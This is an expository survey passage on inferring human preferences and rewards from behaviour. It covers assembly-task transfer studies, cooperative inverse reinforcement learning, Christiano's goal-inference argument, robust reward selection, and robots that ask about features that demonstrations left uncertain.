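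A later experiment by Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023), *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, had a robot fetch parts for 18 people building the same aeroplane. Weights from the short task predicted 76.9 per cent of actions. Refitting the weights after each wrong prediction gave 79.2 per cent when starting from random weights and 81.8 per cent when starting from the transferred ones. Seeing how someone began the actual task was thus at least as useful as having seen them do a different one. The predicting robot cut the time people spent waiting by about nine seconds, from roughly three minutes with a robot that waited for requests, but did not measurably shorten the whole job.

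Missing features were a bigger problem than missing weights. In a follow-up with ten new participants, the researchers removed the feature for continuing with the same part. Accuracy was 71 per cent when the robot could only refit its remaining weights, and 84 per cent when it could also ask the person which new feature mattered. In the 2021 experiment, one student seems to have left the propellers until last for fear of breaking them, a concern that none of the six features could represent.

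The choice of the first task matters too. *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences* (Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 people on an online assembly game. Preference weights learned from a task that let people choose the order predicted 42 per cent of actions in a longer task. Weights from a task that forced everyone into the same order, and so revealed nothing about the individual, predicted 36 per cent. The researchers noticed that a fair number of participants often changed their preferences between tasks.

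In a second experiment, 19 people assembled the aeroplane in person. Two short tasks allowed any order, but the weights learned from them predicted 81 and 75 per cent of actions. In the less useful task, all the actions that needed the same tool also needed the same part, so nobody could tell whether a person wanted to keep the same tool or the same part. The parking example had the same problem, because the driver's considerate space was always in the shade.

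### What the assembly studies leave open

Even a correct prediction on a new task can come from the wrong weights. In an example from the 2024 paper, a traveller gives time a weight of 0.8 and money a weight of 0.2. Their route on one map fits those weights, but it also fits a time weight of 0.8 and a money weight of 0.9. Both pairs predict the same route on a second map, so an observer who picked the wrong pair would predict that route correctly while overestimating the traveller's dislike of spending by a factor of 4.5. If a short cut saved two units of time and cost four units of money, the traveller would take it, because the time is worth 1.6 to them and the money 0.8. The observer would expect them to refuse, because a money weight of 0.9 makes the money worth 3.6.

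The assembly experiments also lack two important comparisons. Nemlekar and colleagues did not predict one student's actions using weights from the other students. If nearly everyone dislikes changing tools, those weights might do just as well, and the 3.8-point gain would reflect a common tendency instead of an individual's preferences. They also did not compare their predictions with those of a model that simply picks the fastest order. Students were asked to plan to finish as fast as possible, and keeping hold of a tool saves time, so this baseline would be harder to beat than picking actions at random.

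Direct evidence that a person's inferred preferences carry over to other tasks is thin. The clearest results come from one research group's small experiments, which used closely similar tasks and mostly the same aeroplane. Driving records could provide a better test. Researchers could fit reward weights to one driver's weekday trips, predict that driver's weekend trips, and compare the predictions with the fastest routes and with predictions from weights fitted to all the other drivers. A closed road would make the test harder, because the driver could not repeat a familiar route. Neither the taxi study nor the Google Maps study fitted a separate reward to each driver, although both papers suggest personalising the model.

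## Can an inferred reward be used to specify human goals?

A reward learned from a driver's weekday trips might predict their weekend trips well, even when roads are closed, and still be unsafe to use in a machine that plans trips for them. The driver chooses among the few routes that occur to them, but the machine can consider every route on the map, including some the driver would find absurd.

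### Predicting, advising and maximising

A traffic planner can use an inferred reward to predict which road people will take. A household robot can treat an inferred reward as evidence about what its owner wants, alongside the owner's instructions and answers to questions. A machine can also adopt the reward as its objective and do whatever scores highest.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes each use of an inferred reward by a loss, the harm a choice would do if a given reward were the true one. For imitation, the loss is the difference in total reward between the demonstrator's policy and the copy. A perfect copy has no loss under any reward, so imitation doesn't require knowing which of the rewards that fit the behaviour is the true one. For planning in a new environment, the loss is how far the chosen policy falls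 short of the best one there. This loss can differ greatly between rewards that fit the same behaviour.

Maximising an inferred reward is its most demanding use, because behaviour constrains the reward only in situations that people get into. In a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note that a reward can fit a demonstrator's behaviour perfectly and still take any value in states the demonstrator never reaches. Errors in those states hardly affect predictions of what the person will do in familiar surroundings. But a system that maximises the reward searches for the states where it is highest, and some of the highest values will be errors.

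Suppose a robot cook compares a household's favourite dish, which it correctly values at 3, with new dishes that are all really worth 0. Its estimates for the new dishes have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. With ten new dishes, at least one will outscore the favourite about 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000, this will happen about 74 per cent of the time, so a more capable cook, with more dishes to choose from, would serve worse dinners.

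Using the reward as evidence is safer, because an instruction or an answer can overrule it before the machine acts.

### Learning while staying uncertain

Russell and several co-workers argue that a machine should learn what people want from their behaviour without treating its current estimate as final. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from two flaws in simply inferring a person's reward and giving it to a robot. First, a robot that learned its owner's desire for coffee would want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the owner's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, IRL assumes people act as efficiently as they would alone, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would also point out the spare coffee and explain what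 to do if the pot is left on the heat.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which a person and a robot both act and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action, and θ is whatever only the person knows about the reward. The robot starts with a prior over the possible values of θ. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot about θ, and the robot has a reason to learn it.

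In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Someone acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the person did this, the robot would infer that paperclips are better and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. An observer who assumed that the person was acting alone would conclude from this choice that θ was exactly 0.5.

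Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to ask. Suppose the robot cook thinks a dish is worth 1 to its owner with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2, and that serving nothing is worth 0. Serving the dish without asking is worth 0.2 on average. If the robot asks first, it can serve the dish only when the owner wants it, which is worth 0.8 on average. Even if the question annoys the owner enough to subtract 0.1, asking is worth 0.7. A robot that had replaced its beliefs with the average value of 0.2 would serve the dish without asking.

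For years, researchers could solve such games only in very small settings. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation required and dropped the assumption that the person is rational. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, then applied the approach to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The player knows which house they want, and the assistant has to work it out by watching. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

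A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the reward and the player's next actions, and uses these predictions to search ahead. With its help, a simulated player placed or broke 158 blocks instead of 200, and the share of the house completed rose from 71 to 80 per cent. Real players needed significantly fewer actions too, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections, so when it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

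Researchers are still developing the approach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which several goals call for the same efficient action, so ordinary inference cannot tell the goals apart. The robot can learn the goal in a single step if the person chooses actions that teach it the goal and the robot expects this. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let a person and an assistant learn to cooperate over repeated rounds.

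*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that cooperative IRL replaces the problem of specifying a reward with that of specifying a prior over rewards, and that nobody can prescribe how users will behave towards the machine. Laidlaw and colleagues partly answer these objections by taking the possible goals from a collection of houses and learning a model of the player from examples. But no comparable collection of correctly labelled human values exists, and Laidlaw and colleagues say that an accurate model of the person is essential.

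*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It grants that representing uncertainty is an improvement, but points out that a machine can be uncertain about which utility function a person has while still assuming that they have one. If no single function describes what the person wants, more observation will only lead the machine to the closest approximation. A defender could reply that an approximation is good enough if the machine keeps accepting corrections, though this relies on people noticing when the machine goes wrong.

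### Would unlimited data be enough?

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Christiano argues that inferring goals would be hard even with unlimited data. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers this problem wide open. Interviewing the person would add no information, because the table already includes their answer to every question, and someone would still have to decide which answers to believe.

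The difficulty comes from wanting the machine to do better than the person. A perfectly accurate model of someone reproduces their mistakes, so a machine that follows it can only match that person. To improve on their choices, the machine needs a model of human error to identify which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano concludes that this error model is the main part of the problem.

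Suppose a parent playing chess with their child leaves a queen undefended. A helpful adviser would warn the parent if this was a mistake, but the warning would spoil the game if the parent was letting the child win. A model can predict the move perfectly without distinguishing the two cases, so training it to predict better will not necessarily teach it the difference. Asking what the human brain optimises would not solve the problem either. Christiano suggests that the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people want machines to pursue for them.

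Armstrong and Mindermann formalised this argument. The best reply is again to use tasks with a known goal. Players in tournament games want to win, so an observer can learn from these games what blunders look like. This could help the observer interpret games whose purpose is unclear, if people make the same kinds of mistake in both. A reader commenting on Christiano's essay suggests that when a person's preference is unclear, a machine could protect their ability to choose for themselves, even if this satisfies fewer preferences. But the machine would still need some idea of which choices matter to the person.

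An observer that stays uncertain about the reward, as in cooperative IRL, still needs an error model. In the heater example, every press will make an observer who wrongly thinks the person knows about the new wiring more certain of a false conclusion, that the person doesn't care about warmth.

### Inferring only the goal of the task

A less ambitious aim is to infer what someone wants in one kind of task, without inferring the rest of their values. Christiano agrees that this can work in narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. With the Minecraft assistant, for example, the designers knew what form a goal could take, and a player could see at once when a wall was too high. For tasks like this, a machine that works as well as an expert is useful, so it may not have to identify which of the expert's habits are mistakes.

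Few real tasks are as self-contained as the game, where only the blocks matter. A robot could build a real house exactly to plan but block the neighbour's drive with bricks. Someone would have to give it the relevant limits, or it would have to learn them from other tasks. Learning them would again require finding preferences that people have in everything they do. Christiano expects goal inference to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because these have such wide consequences.

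### Working for pay, following orders and acting from habit

Even a correctly inferred task goal may belong to someone else, such as an employer. Suppose a courier takes the motorway on 88 per cent of working trips and 50 per cent of trips on days off, which gives log-odds of about 2 and 0. If the employer pays a bonus for speed that is worth 2 to the courier, both records fit a courier with no preference between the roads. An observer who saw only the working trips and didn't know about the bonus would infer a strong liking for motorways. Thousands of deliveries to new addresses would strengthen that conclusion, because the bonus applies to all of them.

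The courier's trips on days off show that their route choices differ from those at work, but not why. The courier might prefer speed at work and scenery at leisure. The employer might have told them to use the motorway, or they might be following a habit from their first week. Paying them by the hour for a month would help narrow down the explanations. If the motorway's share of trips fell to half, the bonus would be the likely explanation. If it stayed at 88 per cent, an instruction, a habit or a preference specific to work would remain possible.

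The explanation for the courier's behaviour matters for predicting deliveries only if something changes, but it matters from the start for setting a machine's goals. A car that had learned from the working trips would hurry the courier along the motorway on holiday. *The Specification Trap* calls this a gap between "is" and "ought", because IRL treats facts about what people do as instructions for what a machine should do. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and wishes they could stop gives the observer conflicting evidence about what they want, and the smoking isn't necessarily the better guide just because it happens more often.

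*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the problem of context. It separates what a value means in a particular setting from how heavily a person weighs it. For example, someone may care equally about safety in the kitchen and on the road, but safety means handling knives carefully in one and keeping a long braking distance in the other. The method learns both parts from comparisons and demonstrations, and the paper tests it in simulations of firefighting and of route choice on roads modelled on Shanghai's. In the road simulation, the values are correlated, so it is harder to tell which one a traveller is pursuing. The method also assumes that values are the main guide to behaviour, so it would wrongly treat the courier's bonus as a value.

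### Choosing when many rewards fit

When several rewards fit the data, most methods pick one of them and act as though it were true. In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option whose worst-case loss is smallest:

x\* = arg min over x of [ max over compatible r of L(r, x) ]

Here x is what the observer has to choose, such as a policy or a prediction, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. Each demonstration or comparison rules out some rewards, and the compatible rewards are those that remain. Demonstrations don't have to be optimal. The observer can assume just that each one comes within some margin t of the best possible result, which allows for human errors without describing them. A larger margin leaves more compatible rewards, and one that is too small may exclude the true reward.

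They illustrate this with Alice, a simulated person who likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees. An observer must estimate how much more reward Alice would get from always steering right along a road than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the compatible rewards give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.20, which is at most 0.82 from the truth, while an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by up to 1.64. Halving the worst error helps, but the range still includes zero, so the observer doesn't yet know which policy Alice prefers.

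The original heater constrains the prediction even less. However long the observer watches the person use the old wiring, the behaviour fits any probability between 0 and 1 that the person will press "stay" in the cold room after the buttons swap. The robust prediction is 0.5, with a worst-case error of 0.5, which is no better than knowing nothing. If the observer then asks whether the person prefers the room warm or cold, and the person says warm, the compatible predictions run from 0.20 to 1. The robust prediction becomes 0.60, with a worst-case error of 0.40. The true probability for the person with the warmth reward is 0.65.

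In their second paper, Lazzati and Metelli say that worst-case planning may be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. It also requires a limit on the size of rewards, since otherwise the worst case can be infinitely bad. They propose averaging the compatible rewards instead, using weights that favour no policy in advance. For a soft-optimal person who visits every state, the average is the logarithm of the person's action probabilities, apart from scale and a constant.

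For the heater, this is the button reward again, so after the rewiring a machine that maximised it would cool a warm room and then keep it cold. Lazzati and Metelli ran a similar simulation in a grid where the controls for moving left, right, up and down were reversed. Their method tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions even though these now led the opposite way. Averaging may be a fair choice for an observer who knows nothing about people, but an observer who knows that people use heaters to keep warm can choose a better reward.

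### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

If a machine can identify which parts of the reward are uncertain, it can ask about them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. This could be because they don't care about the laptop, or because they were too busy with the cup to think about it. In the paper's model, only the product of attention and preference affects behaviour, so a preference of strength 2 with half attention produces the same behaviour as one of strength 1 with full attention.

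Their method has four steps:

1. Measure how much each feature, such as the distance from the laptop, varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to the feature, and work out which features the person probably neglected.
3. Name those features to the person and ask for new demonstrations that take them into account.
4. Fit one reward to both sets, relying on the new demonstrations for the named features and on the original ones for the rest.

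A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as the distance from an apple. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, the method generally did better than asking about randomly chosen features.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand. In one condition, the robot only requested more demonstrations. In another, it first showed the behaviour it had learned, and in the third, it named the neglected feature. The researchers scored each learned reward by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest, on a scale set by the best and worst test trajectories. The new demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but lowered it by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more and by 0.016 when it showed its learned behaviour.

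Much of the benefit came from the fourth step. Without the special weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation also lowered the score, by 0.017. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. However, the weighting is justified only if the robot knows what the person was attending to, and telling the person what to attend to is a good way to ensure that. The explanation did lead people to let the other features vary more.

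People who struggle to convey everything in one demonstration will find it hard to give another. *Asking Smarter Questions* therefore has the robot show the person two trajectories and ask which is better. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person attended to, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks mostly about the neglected features. Across 20 simulated set-ups, this improved the score over a standard method by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in a kitchen where the robot had to avoid approaching a person or pointing a utensil at them.

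The paper also reports a test with 12 people, with and without the improved starting beliefs and with and without an explanation of what the robot was unsure about. Each change significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found the questions easier with an explanation, but didn't clearly prefer having one.

Explanations can also narrow people's answers too much. If someone compares two trajectories only by their distance from the laptop, the answer doesn't show how much spilled coffee they would accept to avoid the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the score later fell as the robot kept asking only about that feature. One participant said they liked being the one to balance the features.

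In both studies with people, the researchers supplied the preferences and made sure that the explanations named the right feature, so the results don't test whether the robot would notice a gap in its knowledge of what people really want. Both methods also start from a fixed list of features. A robot using them could ask about a laptop if the list included one, but not about a concern missing from the list, such as the aeroplane builder's apparent fear of breaking the propellers.
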